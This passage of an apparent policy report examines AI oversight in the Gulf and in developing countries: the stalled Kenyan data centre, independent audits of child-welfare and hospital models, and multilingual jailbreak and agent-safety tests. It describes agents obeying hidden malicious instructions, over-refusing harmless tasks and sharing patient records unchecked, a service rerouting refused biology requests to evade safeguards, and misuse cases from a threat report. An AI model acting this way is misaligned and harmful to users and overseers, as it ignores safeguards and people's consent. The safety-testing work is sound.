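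Companies test their own models as well. G42 and the government institute behind Falcon both signed voluntary safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and G42 later published a framework for managing dangerous capabilities. Inception, the G42 company that develops Jais, publishes a benchmark of Arabic models, including Jais. Others can learn from it, but Inception has an interest in how its own model ranks.

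Gulf government bodies have concentrated on principles and self-assessment. Dubai offers organisations a tool for rating the ethics of their own AI systems. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, publishes ethical principles and encourages organisations to assess themselves against them. SDAIA also developed the ALLaM model, so the same authority has promoted AI, built it and written guidance on it.

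Independent testing is harder to secure where the state owns much of the industry. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. An official who found a serious fault in a G42 system would be reporting on a company controlled by one of the country's most powerful people. The official might still report it, but outsiders could more easily trust a favourable report if testers had to publish their results or came from abroad.

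The Responsible AI Future Foundation raises a similar problem. G42, Microsoft and MBZUAI set it up in Abu Dhabi in February 2025 to promote standards and good practice in the Middle East and across the Global South. It supports research on the technical and ethical sides of AI, and its founders have the expertise for this. But Microsoft owns part of G42, and both companies sell AI to the countries the foundation hopes to guide. A government in Africa could reasonably use the foundation's research and still want someone else to test the companies' products.

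### What happened to the Kenyan data centre

Gulf companies also want to sell AI abroad. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Segun and colleagues list Microsoft's partnership with G42, along with the expansion of the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba, among the outside influences that could undermine African control over AI.

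The most ambitious attempt so far was in Kenya. In May 2024 G42 and Microsoft announced an initial investment of $1 billion, whose main project was a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria. It was to open within 24 months of final contracts and supply Microsoft's cloud and AI services to East Africa. G42 had also begun training an open-source model in Swahili and English, and the partners promised a start-up laboratory in Nairobi and cybersecurity training for more than 2,000 people a year.

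In return, Kenya was to adopt a "cloud-first" policy that would encourage government bodies to move their data and computing to the cloud. The partners hoped to serve Kenya from the UAE until the data centre was ready. They also proposed a "trusted data zone", in which data stored in Kenya could stay under the law of the country it came from. The announcement covered privacy and security in some detail but didn't provide for independent tests of the AI models that Kenyans would use.

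The companies never started building the data center in Kenya. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) reported that Kenya's technology ministry had asked the Treasury for the money the project needed, but the Treasury did not approve it. In spring 2026 President William Ruto blamed a lack of electricity, saying that running the site would have meant cutting off power to half of Kenya.

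The numbers support only part of that explanation. *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (allAfrica, 2026) quotes an adviser at Kenya's investment agency as saying the project would begin with a 100 MW pilot and grow to 1 GW. Kenya generates about 3,000 MW. The full project would have needed a third of that, which was clearly too much, but the pilot would have needed only about 3%. The full project also could not have been built for $1 billion, since Stargate UAE costs $30 billion for the same capacity.

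Money and risk probably mattered more. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reports that Microsoft and G42 wanted the Kenyan government to commit to paying for a set amount of capacity every year, and that talks broke down when it couldn't guarantee as much as Microsoft asked. The investment adviser said such guarantees would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers in a private sector investment". The companies' request was understandable, because East Africa's data centres together drew only about 30 MW in 2025 and nobody could be sure of finding customers for a site more than three times that size.

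The project's status is still disputed. According to the allAfrica article, it "did not proceed", but a senior official at Kenya's technology ministry insisted it was "not failed or withdrawn" (Ranasinghe, 2026, *Microsoft Data Center Delayed in Africa On Payment Agreements*). In September, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called it the company's most stalled African project. The partners may yet build something smaller.

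The collapse deprived Kenya of local computing power that researchers might have used. It also spared the country a long commitment to pay for that computing power and left it freer to choose another supplier. It's hard to say whether Kenyans would have been safer with the data centre, because the plan didn't specify who would check the services running on it.

### Could the Gulf test AI for its neighbours?

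An optimist could see the Gulf as a natural regional host for testing. It has money, chips, electricity and researchers who work in Arabic, a language also spoken across North Africa. Microsoft's research lab in Abu Dhabi has helped train models for languages spoken in Malawi, Tanzania, Kenya, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The people and texts used to build those models could also help produce test questions.

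Cheaper computing would help African evaluators. Renting an Nvidia H100 chip in Africa cost about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, compared with a global average of $7.32. An African team could save money by renting chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet if Emirati suppliers charged close to that average or gave evaluators a discount.

American rules might limit which foreign users could work on the most advanced chips, and the monitoring system could reveal what those users were testing. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the Iranian attacks, so evaluators would want a second site elsewhere. The bigger difficulty is that the likely hosts are also suppliers and investors. If a centre run by G42 approved an AI service that G42 wanted to sell to Kenya, the Kenyan health ministry would have good reason to ask for another opinion.

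The public evidence better supports the pessimistic view that the Gulf shows how a country can buy AI adoption and computing power without gaining independent oversight. The UAE has had world-leading use of AI, large data centres and years of state support, but its most visible controls protect American chips, and its published testing comes mainly from universities and from companies with products to sell. The main weakness of this view is that it relies on what Gulf governments publish, and they may know more about their systems than they disclose.

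The Gulf states could still become useful hosts if they supplied computing power without controlling the evaluations run on it. For example, Kenyan evaluators could rent Emirati chips to test an open-weight model with their own questions in Swahili, then publish the results in Nairobi without asking G42 or the UAE government for approval.

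## What stays unknown where AI systems are not tested?

A government can usually find out what an AI system costs and how often its staff use it. Without a test, it may not know how many people the system misses, how often its warnings are wrong, or whether its safeguards work in the languages its citizens speak. Outsiders have published very few tests of systems in use in middle-income countries, but those few revealed serious faults the operators had not identified.

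### Fewer than twenty published audits

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in the past ten years across the Global South, defined as Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. In Latin America's public sector alone, researchers have documented 234 algorithms, and for most of them the public can't find out who runs them or whether they are still in use.

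The count includes only structured examinations of a particular system, with documented findings, by people outside the organisation that built it. It excludes journalism, advocacy and studies of whether a country is "ready" for AI. Under the strictest definition, the total falls to between ten and fifteen. The count includes no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

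The audit total is hard to reproduce because the study names eight audits, two of them unreleased, and doesn't list the rest or describe a systematic search. GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at a Chilean university, has assessed more than a dozen government models since 2021 and published summaries, so that series must have been counted as one case or left out. Still, no plausible correction would bring the number of audits close to the number of systems.

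Unpublished audits are a bigger source of doubt. Eticas, the organisation behind the study, has done three audits in Latin America that meet its own definition, and the institutions that commissioned them released only one. If other auditors have had similar experiences, some governments know more about their systems than the public does.

Eticas also has a commercial interest in the subject, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard openly acknowledge. Its commercial arm sells audits, its nonprofit arm published the study, and the two want funders to require independent audits, which would probably bring Eticas more work. Their comparison with rich countries is weaker than their count of published audits in the Global South, because it sets that count against the 524 British companies that sell AI assurance. A fair comparison would count published audits in both places. They also report that in New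 York City, where a law requires bias audits of hiring software, fewer than 5% of the employers it covers had published one.

### A child-welfare model with a score of 0.94

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government used to find children at risk. The government had developed it with an academic centre on another continent. The model used 280 variables from seven administrative sources, including the census, school records and criminal records, to score 3.9 million children. Every month it produced lists for local childhood offices in pilot areas and suggested an alert for each child in the top 5% of scores.

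The developers could not measure risk to a child directly, so they trained the model to predict whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family. This happened to about 3 in 1,000 children. The model's headline score was 0.94 on a standard measure, the area under the ROC curve. This means that the model ranks a randomly chosen separated child above a randomly chosen other child 94% of the time.

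The 94% figure is neither the share of alerts that are right nor the share of cases the model catches, which was 73% at the threshold in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't give the share of alerts that were correct, but it can be worked out from their figures. The counts below do not appear in the study. They apply its three rates to 100,000 children (0.3% are cases, 5% get an alert, 73% of cases are caught).

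| | Later separated from family | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| No alert | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about 4% of the alerts are correct, and 81 children who were later separated got no alert. A caseworker who had heard that the model was "94% accurate" would probably trust its alerts too much and worry too little about a child without one.

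The model can still be useful even though only 4% of its alerts were correct. A child with an alert was about 15 times as likely as the average child to be separated later. Even a perfect model would have been right in only 6% of its alerts, because it had to flag 5,000 children when there were only 300 cases. How much harm the wrong alerts do depends on how officials respond. If a caseworker calls to offer help, 4,781 unnecessary calls may be acceptable, but if each alert opens an investigation, thousands of families would be investigated without good cause.

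The table also doesn't show which children were abused, which is what the government most wanted to know. The developers tested five possible targets and chose separation because the model could predict it best. But many children who suffer serious abuse are never separated from their families, sometimes because the agency has no capacity or never hears of them. Some of the 4,781 "wrong" alerts may therefore have been for children who needed help, and nobody knows how many abused children the model missed.

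The developers left out 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information on their parents when they trained and tested the model. The government scored these children every month even though there was no measure of the model's performance for them.

Eticas also found that scores rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, and concluded that the model was in practice a poverty detector. Indigenous children got higher scores on average, although the developers had deliberately withheld information on who was indigenous from the model. The predictions may still have been accurate, since officials may have separated poor and indigenous children more often. If so, the model was repeating officials' past decisions, including any unfair ones.

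Eticas delivered its report in March 2020. The institutions that commissioned it never released it, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard still can't name the country. They assume the model is still in use. Outsiders can't check the findings or learn whether the government acted on them.

### Alerts for young men and young women in a Brazilian hospital

Robot Laura is a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating. By 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits in 40 hospitals and clinics. Eticas audited it that year for the Inter-American Development Bank, and the developer took part voluntarily. It is the only audit from Eticas' Latin American work that is publicly available in full.

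The Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* describes data on 2,874 patients at one hospital in southern Brazil in 2020, 421 of whom died. The AI system predicted that 31.2% of the men would die, and 17.4% did. It predicted that 26.2% of the women would die, and 12.3% did. The system was designed to overestimate because a false alarm in a hospital usually does less harm than a missed emergency.

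Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the alerts for men were correct, compared with 39.3% of those for women. Staff who notice the more frequent false alarms for young women may start to take their alerts less seriously. The system also missed women in this age group who were in danger at 1.43 times the comparison rate, above the audit's limit of 1.25. This problem was not visible in the average for each sex, which showed 5% to 6% of cases missed.

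The data included only 360 patients aged 18 to 39, men and women combined, and only some of them triggered an alert, so a few different outcomes could have changed the percentages considerably. Each hospital also sets its own alert thresholds with the developer, so the gap may be larger or smaller elsewhere. The audit is a good reason to check the other hospitals, but it can't replace those checks.

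Eticas found some problems unrelated to predictions. Robot Laura identified patients by bed number instead of name, which made it fairly easy to work out who they were. The developer told hospitals' technical and clinical managers about the system's overall error rates, but not all staff learned how accuracy differed between groups of patients.

Eticas has also made thirteen shorter assessments in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with the German development agency GIZ. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that all thirteen found risks the teams could act on. One covered a service that uses a language model to advise farmers in Kenya and India. Its team had checked answers against prepared questions and had people review sensitive topics, but it had no structured defence against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the model will read) and no plan for handling AI incidents.

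### Safeguards in ten languages

A team that builds a service on a general-purpose model also depends on that model's safeguards. The Network of AI safety institutes has tested whether such safeguards work as well in other languages as in English, in an exercise that the UK AI Security Institute dates to February 2025. Kenya took part in that exercise and in a later one on AI agents, which are systems that plan, use software tools and carry out tasks.

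In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), Singapore's institute ran two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreak attempts. Another language model graded the answers, and then people who knew each language graded them too. The agent test in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used Hindi instead of Cantonese and Malay.

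| | Safeguards across languages | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10, including Swahili | 9, including Swahili |
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | A larger closed model (A) and a smaller open-weight model (B), both unnamed |
| Size of test | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
| Average safe results, by human graders | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% (A) and 23% (B) |
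| Swahili results | About 50% on jailbreak attempts for at least one model | 50.6% (A) and 19.9% (B) |
| Disagreement between human and automated graders | Up to 18.9%, in Japanese | 15% to 41%, depending on language and grader |

In the language test, most results outside English were slightly worse, and every language stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. Even in Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of digital text, scores on jailbreak attempts fell to about 50% for at least one model. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, it scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

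The Kenyan team found problems that a percentage doesn't show. Some answers to Swahili prompts mixed Swahili and English, repeated the question or answered a different one. Sometimes a model refused in English but gave part of the harmful answer in Swahili before refusing. The two models also differed by as much as 31 points in Swahili on some kinds of harm, so an agency in Nairobi that chose between them based on their English results could easily have picked the less safe one.

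Translation also caused problems. Canada's team graded the Cantonese answers by Canadian law and found that a prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the copyright had expired in Canada. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, which requires people who know both the language and the local law.

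The automated grader was less reliable than the overall disagreement rates suggest. In one set of 800 Japanese answers, 400 from each model, human graders found 111 unacceptable. The automated grader accepted 59 of those 111, more than half, even though it disagreed with people about acceptability in only 7% of all the answers. The child-welfare model's score of 0.94 was similarly misleading because most cases were harmless and easy to get right.

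Human and automated graders usually disagreed when an answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. Japan's team noted that the human graders could see the automated grades as they worked. This may have made them agree more often, so the true disagreement could be higher.

### Agents that use tools

An agent's mistakes can be more serious than bad answers, because an agent can send money or files itself. Seah and colleagues gave their two agents simulated tools, such as email and file storage, so that the agents' actions had no real effects. Some tasks asked for something plainly harmful. Others were harmless requests that involved a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction. A third kind contained a risk that the user hadn't noticed, such as two possible recipients with the same name. Kenya contributed ten tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation.

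An agent passed if it refused the harmful request, ignored the hidden instruction or asked the user to clarify. It could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using a tool wrongly, so the low pass rates reflect some incompetence as well as unsafe behavior.

In Swahili, model A's pass rate was a little above its average and model B's was a little below, so Swahili did not stand out as the weakest language. With 156 tasks and a single run, chance could move a rate near 50% by about eight points in either direction, so small differences between languages mean little. The difference of about 31 points between the two models in Swahili is far too large to be due to chance.

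The Kenyan graders could understand both agents' output in every task, although model B often switched to English, staying in Swahili only 74% of the time. Clear output makes unsafe behaviour harder for an ordinary user to notice. The two agents together passed only 23% of the Swahili tasks in which the request was openly harmful. Model A, the safer of the two, agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking or whether the patients had consented. A health ministry would want to know this before giving an agent access to its files.

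Two automated graders were worse at judging agents than the single grader had been at judging answers. They disagreed with people in about 40% of Swahili cases, and disagreement was also among the highest in Telugu and Hindi. They were usually more lenient than people, though not in Mandarin. An agency that relied on them to save money would probably get results that were too reassuring, particularly in languages where it had few other tests.

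*Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) states that the main aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models. Seah and colleagues therefore left the agents unnamed, which is reasonable for research but means that a buyer can't use the results to choose a product.

### More African languages, but often older models

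*LSR* (2026) compares model safety in English and four West African languages, including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo. It reports that a model with a 90% safety rate in English may fail 35% to 55% of the time in these languages. The Network found a much smaller gap for Swahili and the other languages it tested. The tests used different prompts, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a result in Swahili may not apply to Hausa.

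*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. The success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. English was not safe either. When models engaged with a hostile prompt, as many as 63% of responses in English and 50% in Pidgin were harmful.

The same study found that a model can look safe because it doesn't understand the question. Most of the models understood Yoruba poorly, which made attacks seem less successful. Aya 101, a model trained for many languages, including African ones, understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts. If a later version understood Yoruba well but had no better safeguards, it could be more dangerous in Yoruba while appearing only to have improved. Testers therefore have to measure comprehension and safety together, and repeat both tests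 after each update.

The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may be safer in Yoruba, or they may understand more of the harmful requests. A Nigerian ministry choosing a model in December 2026 can't tell which from these results.

Researchers are also building better test material. *AfriGuard* (2026) describes two new benchmarks for African languages. TukaBench uses locally realistic situations and includes harmless requests, so it can detect models that refuse too much. UbuntuGuard bases its hostile prompts on written policies. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) uses Google's Gemini to grade Hausa answers on safety, helpfulness and quality. This is an affordable way to test thousands of answers, but the Network's results suggest that Hausa speakers should check many of the grades, especially where Gemini finds no harm.

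The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, also acknowledges in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can be less effective outside English, particularly in low-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages.

### Is the shortage one of money or of skills?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare because nobody requires or pays for them. They think people will learn to audit once there is steady work, so the lack of skills mostly results from the lack of demand. They point out that small teams carried out all of Eticas' audits and assessments on modest budgets, and that each one happened because a funder chose to pay for it. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028 but sets aside less than 0.5% of that for oversight and governance.

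Segun and colleagues put more weight on what African evaluators lack, especially technical skills and computing power. They also note that African developers often lack good, structured data. An auditor would have the same problem, because they can't check a system's predictions without records of what happened to patients or children.

They disagree partly because they have different tests in mind. The Robot Laura audit used 2,874 records, which an ordinary laptop can handle, but it needed a cooperative developer and people who understood both statistics and hospitals. Running thousands of long tests on a large open-weight model requires expensive chips. Money can buy computing time, though, so the shortage that Segun and colleagues describe is partly a shortage of funds. In its language test, the Network got around the shortage by dividing the work. Singapore ran the models, and Kenya supplied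 people who could judge the Swahili answers.

Some audits failed for reasons that neither explanation covers. The public learned nothing for six years about the child-welfare model, even though Eticas had the money, skills and data to examine it. Amnesty International, a large human rights organisation, tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access to it. The Gulf states publish little independent testing despite having money and computing power. These cases support the claim that someone has to require audits, but they also suggest that funding would achieve little without rights to inspect systems and publish the results.

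Chile's experience is consistent with both views. According to the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index's *Ethical Algorithms*, GobLab's director sought money from the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation laboratory for a project on ethical algorithms, which began in 2020. The funding came before GobLab's assessments, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard would expect. But it went to a university laboratory that already had staff able to do the work, and a similar grant might have achieved less in a country without such a laboratory.

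Eticas' own record shows that an experienced outside team can assess systems in Uganda or Ghana cheaply, but it also leaves open whether enough local people could do the same.

A funder could find out whether money, skills or computing power limits local audits by offering to pay for audits in several countries and inviting local teams to apply. If qualified teams applied and produced sound audits, lack of money was the main obstacle. If few applied, or their reports missed faults that experienced auditors later found in the same systems, lack of skill was a limit. To test the effect of computing power, the funder could give half of the teams free access to chips and compare what each group could test. The funder would also have to guarantee every team access to the systems and the right to publish. Otherwise, a ministry's refusal could be mistaken for a lack of skill.

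The comparison would need to run for several years. Galdon Clavell and Magaard expect skills to grow after demand appears, so a shortage of good applicants in the first year would fit either explanation. If the shortage persisted after five years of steady funding, their argument would be much harder to defend.

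## Does weak oversight in one country raise the risk in others?

Weak oversight in one country can endanger another only if something crosses the border, such as an attacker, a stolen password, a copied model or a fault that both countries' systems share. The size of the risk also depends on how countries' separate efforts combine, which economists studied long before AI became a concern.

### Three ways to add up effort

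A public good benefits people whether or not they helped provide it, and protection from risks that cross borders is partly a public good. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that the amount of a public good isn't always the sum of the contributions to it. He compared three rules for combining contributions. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n countries, and X is the amount of safety they all get.

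| Rule | Formula | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Every contribution helps equally, wherever it comes from |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | One gap lets the danger in, as with a sea wall around an island |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | One success is enough for everyone, as with the discovery of a vaccine |

Suppose three countries contribute 2, 5 and 9 units. Each gets 16 units of safety under total effort (which Hirshleifer called "summation"), 2 under weakest link and 9 under best shot. If the country that contributes least adds one unit, the results become 17, 3 and 9. Under total effort, helping that country therefore does as much good as helping any other. Under weakest link, only helping that country raises safety, and under best shot, helping it adds nothing.

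The rules also affect how tempting it is to leave the work to others. Hirshleifer found that people underprovide a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under total effort, and more under best shot. If a country neglects its stretch of the sea wall, it floods along with everyone else, whereas it can skip vaccine research and hope that someone else will do it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested these predictions in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* with people who contributed in turn, and the results strongly supported them.

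A poor country with no evaluators may want to do its share of the work and still be unable to. Its neighbours have a selfish reason to pay for that work if the weakest-link rule applies, but not if the best-shot rule does.

### Which rule fits which AI risk

An accident while a company trains a frontier model could endanger people everywhere, and that risk depends largely on the least careful developer. This weakest-link rule applies only to the few organisations that can train such a model. Nobody in Nigeria trains one, so weak oversight there doesn't raise this risk.

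Misuse of hosted models also depends on the supplier with the weakest safeguards, since a person refused by one company can try another. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a platform for life scientists that automatically sent sensitive biology requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

With open-weight models, the most permissive developer decides what everyone can download. Once a model is released, the risk depends on police, laboratories and network defenders in many countries. Protection then depends more on their combined effort than on the weakest of them, although a single failure could harm many countries if it led to a pandemic.

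Detecting faults is mostly a best-shot problem, meaning that everyone's protection depends on the most capable tester. If a tester in Singapore finds that a model reveals something dangerous and the supplier fixes it, Kenya benefits too. If a fault appears only in Hausa, though, the tester has to be a Hausa speaker.

Most real risks fall between these rules. A country with poor cyber defences mainly puts itself at risk. It may also make attacks on other countries somewhat easier, but it doesn't determine how safe the whole world is.

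### Fifty countries with a 2% risk each

Suppose, for illustration, that each of 50 countries has an independent 2% chance every year of a serious lapse that spreads to others. Each country then has a 98% chance of getting through the year without one, so the chance that all 50 do is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. The chance of at least one lapse is therefore about 64%.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one lapse in a year |
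|---|---|
| 50 independent countries, 2% each | 64% |
| The same, but one country removes its risk entirely | 63% |
| All 50 countries halve their risk to 1% | 39% |
| 40 careful countries at 0.5%, 10 careless ones at 8% | 64% |
| The same, after the 10 careless countries reach 0.5% | 22% |
| Five groups of 10 countries, each group lapsing together at 2% | 10% |
| All 50 countries lapse together or not at all, at 2% | 2% |
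| 50 independent countries, but one supplier stops nine in ten lapses | 10% |

One country acting alone barely reduces the risk. Improving the ten careless countries cuts it by about two-thirds, whereas removing all the risk in the forty careful ones would only lower it to 57%. If real risks are this unequal, it matters a great deal which countries get help.

When oversight lapses are correlated across countries, a lapse somewhere becomes less likely but a worldwide one becomes more likely. Suppose each of 50 countries has a 2% chance of a lapse each year. On average, one country will lapse per year whether or not the lapses are independent. If they are independent, most years will have at least one lapse. If all 50 countries depend on the same model and lapse together, most years will have none, but about one year in 50 will have a lapse in every country. Correlation reduces the risk if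 a single lapse is enough for disaster, but increases it if countries need unaffected neighbours to help them recover.

The supplier's control greatly reduces the chance of a lapse, but only while it lasts. If that control failed completely in one year out of ten, the average chance would rise from 10% to 15%. If everyone moved to downloaded models that the supplier couldn't control, the chance would return to 64%.

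Nobody knows whether the true figure for a country is 2%, 0.02% or something else, and most lapses probably don't spread at all. The calculation can't show that weak oversight endangers other countries. That would take evidence that lapses spread across borders.

### Do AI companies move to places with few rules?

A common worry is that developers will leave strict countries for lenient ones. Chesterman thinks this is likely. To illustrate the drawbacks of strict rules, he cites stem-cell research, in which the United States fell behind after a 2001 moratorium. He names no AI company that has moved to escape regulation.

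Few AI developers would have moved to countries with weaker oversight, because binding rules on testing are rare and leave little to escape. A frontier developer also needs chips, electricity, money and specialists, and few lenient countries can offer all of these. The Gulf states come closest, but they rely on American chips, which brought closer American supervision. In Kenya, the planned Microsoft and G42 data centre stalled over payment guarantees and power. A company that sells a hosted model doesn't need to move, because it can serve a lightly regulated country from California.

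Small companies can relocate more easily than large ones, but the firms in Anthropic's threat report did not need to operate from a little-known country with lax rules. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to an advertising agency in France, which is subject to some of the strictest AI rules in the world. It also traced an election-manipulation platform to a technology company in Istanbul.

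If the United States or the European Union limited the training of very large models, developers could have a stronger incentive to move that work to a country with a big data centre and no such limit. The obvious candidates would be rich countries with plenty of computing power, not Kenya or Pakistan.

### What the threat report found in Kenya

The Kenyan case in the threat report involved domestic politics and doesn't support the idea that Kenya is a base for attacks on other countries. Anthropic found one person who used Claude to write political posts in batches of 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous comments from ordinary Kenyans. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election. The person also used this method to advertise retail brands.

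Anthropic described the campaign as "entirely domestic" and found no evidence of government involvement. It also gave the campaign the lowest of six ratings for reach, because the posts did not spread beyond a network of fake accounts and local influencers. The case is evidence that someone in Kenya tried to deceive Kenyans with AI, but it does not support the claim that weak oversight in Kenya endangers people in other countries.

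A campaign in Bangladesh was also domestic. One person in a rural district used 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 300 false stories in Bengali for supporters of a party that had lost power. A case in Mali was more serious because the harm came from work for the state. A consultant, probably based in the capital, used Claude to build a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the national intelligence service. The consultant removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. The victims were people in Mali, and a better-equipped government would not have protected them, since the government was the customer.

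### In which direction the harm travelled

The other influence operations in the report mostly crossed borders, often from countries with considerable technical skill into countries with less. In the Central African Republic, one of the world's poorest countries, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write daily pro-Russian material for a local radio station. Anthropic rated the operation's reach at four out of six, the highest of any operation it rated. The Istanbul company's platform ran about a thousand fake accounts and targeted voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic also linked an operation aimed partly at Sudan to officials of the United Arab Emirates.

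Some of the hacking went in the same direction. A group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage broke into a North African government's technology authority and copied more than 300,000 national identity records, though the group's main targets were in Ukraine and other European countries. Students in the Chinese city of Changsha took part in another campaign, which obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

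In these cases, weakly defended countries were more often the victims of risk from abroad than the source of it. Operators also didn't need servers in a poor country to hide their location. Several in the biology cases routed their traffic through computers in the United States, which made them look like American customers.

The report can't show how common any of this is. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, and it could see only the use of Claude. The report would miss a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home, and any country with no Claude users, however poor its oversight. It would therefore be a mistake to compare countries by their number of cases.

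### How a weak organisation can endanger others

The report contains good evidence of the weakest-link problem, but the weak links were organisations rather than countries. The Russian group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi in hotels to reach officials and drone manufacturers staying there. A criminal group broke into a software provider and then took data from roughly 200 of the provider's customers. Anthropic does not say in either case that national oversight was weak where the first victim was based.

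Carelessness with secret keys in one country also created risks in others. Companies that build services on Claude use these keys to connect to it, and some had accidentally published theirs. One French-speaking hacker collected such keys and used them to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, entirely at the owners' expense. The activity was also harder to trace because it appeared to come from the owners. A small company in either Nairobi or Berlin could leak a key like this.

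A country whose banks, hospitals and software companies have poor security is a plausible source of risk to its partners. Testing AI models would do little to reduce that risk. Those organisations mainly need to protect their keys, update their software and notice intruders.

Figures in a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference suggest that most cyber incidents stay within one country's borders. The report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), argues that AI risks inherently cross borders and that no nation can remain unaffected. It also cites the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 incidents in the year to June 2024, of which 322 (about 3%) affected several member states. The figure covers all cyberattacks, not just those that use AI, and an incident with victims in only one country may still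 have an attacker abroad. Even with these limits, the figure is evidence against treating cross-border spread as the normal case.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The agency blamed freely available hacking tools, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October.

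Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive had warned of a coming "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the danger lay in old weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly describes a change in the speed and scale of attacks more than in what attackers want.

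There is strong evidence that attacks with AI have increased, but it doesn't show that weak oversight in middle-income countries contributed to the rise. The NCSC's warning, as Martin describes it, doesn't break the attacks down by country or give the attackers' locations. The agency probably hears most from British organisations. The best-known victim was the European Commission, which is hardly a late adopter without resources.

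The NCSC found that attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that good basic security would have stopped nearly everything it had seen. Organisations without such security will suffer most, and they are probably more common in countries with few security specialists. Attackers were already active there. *Kenya Among the Most Targeted by Cyberattacks in September* (Waweru, 2025) reports that the security company Check Point ranked Kenya second in Africa for attacks that month, behind Angola, where organisations faced an average of 3,045 a week each. Check Point sells protection against such attacks, and its figures don't separate those that used AI.

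### Incidents nobody reports

If a hospital never reports that an AI system missed dying patients, a hospital abroad may buy the same system and repeat the mistake. This is a sensible argument for reporting, but it is hard to test because nobody can count unreported incidents.

Published counts of AI incidents don't settle this question. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a rise from about 400 recorded incidents in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. These figures come from a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The monitor relies on news reports, so a country where few journalists cover AI would look safe. Some of the increase may also reflect greater press interest.

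Anthropic's report on nine influence operations gives some idea of who notices misuse. Anthropic found seven of them through its own detection and investigations. A tip from OpenAI led it to the Kenyan campaign, and a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project on Russian influence, led it to the radio station in the Central African Republic. The report credits no government with first discovering any of the nine.

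National reporting is still useful because a supplier sees only what happens on its own service. Anthropic, for example, can read a request for a false news story but often can't tell who later heard it on the radio. People in the country can, so their knowledge would add to the supplier's records. They are also likely to be the only source of information if the operator uses a downloaded model.

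### The same fault in many countries

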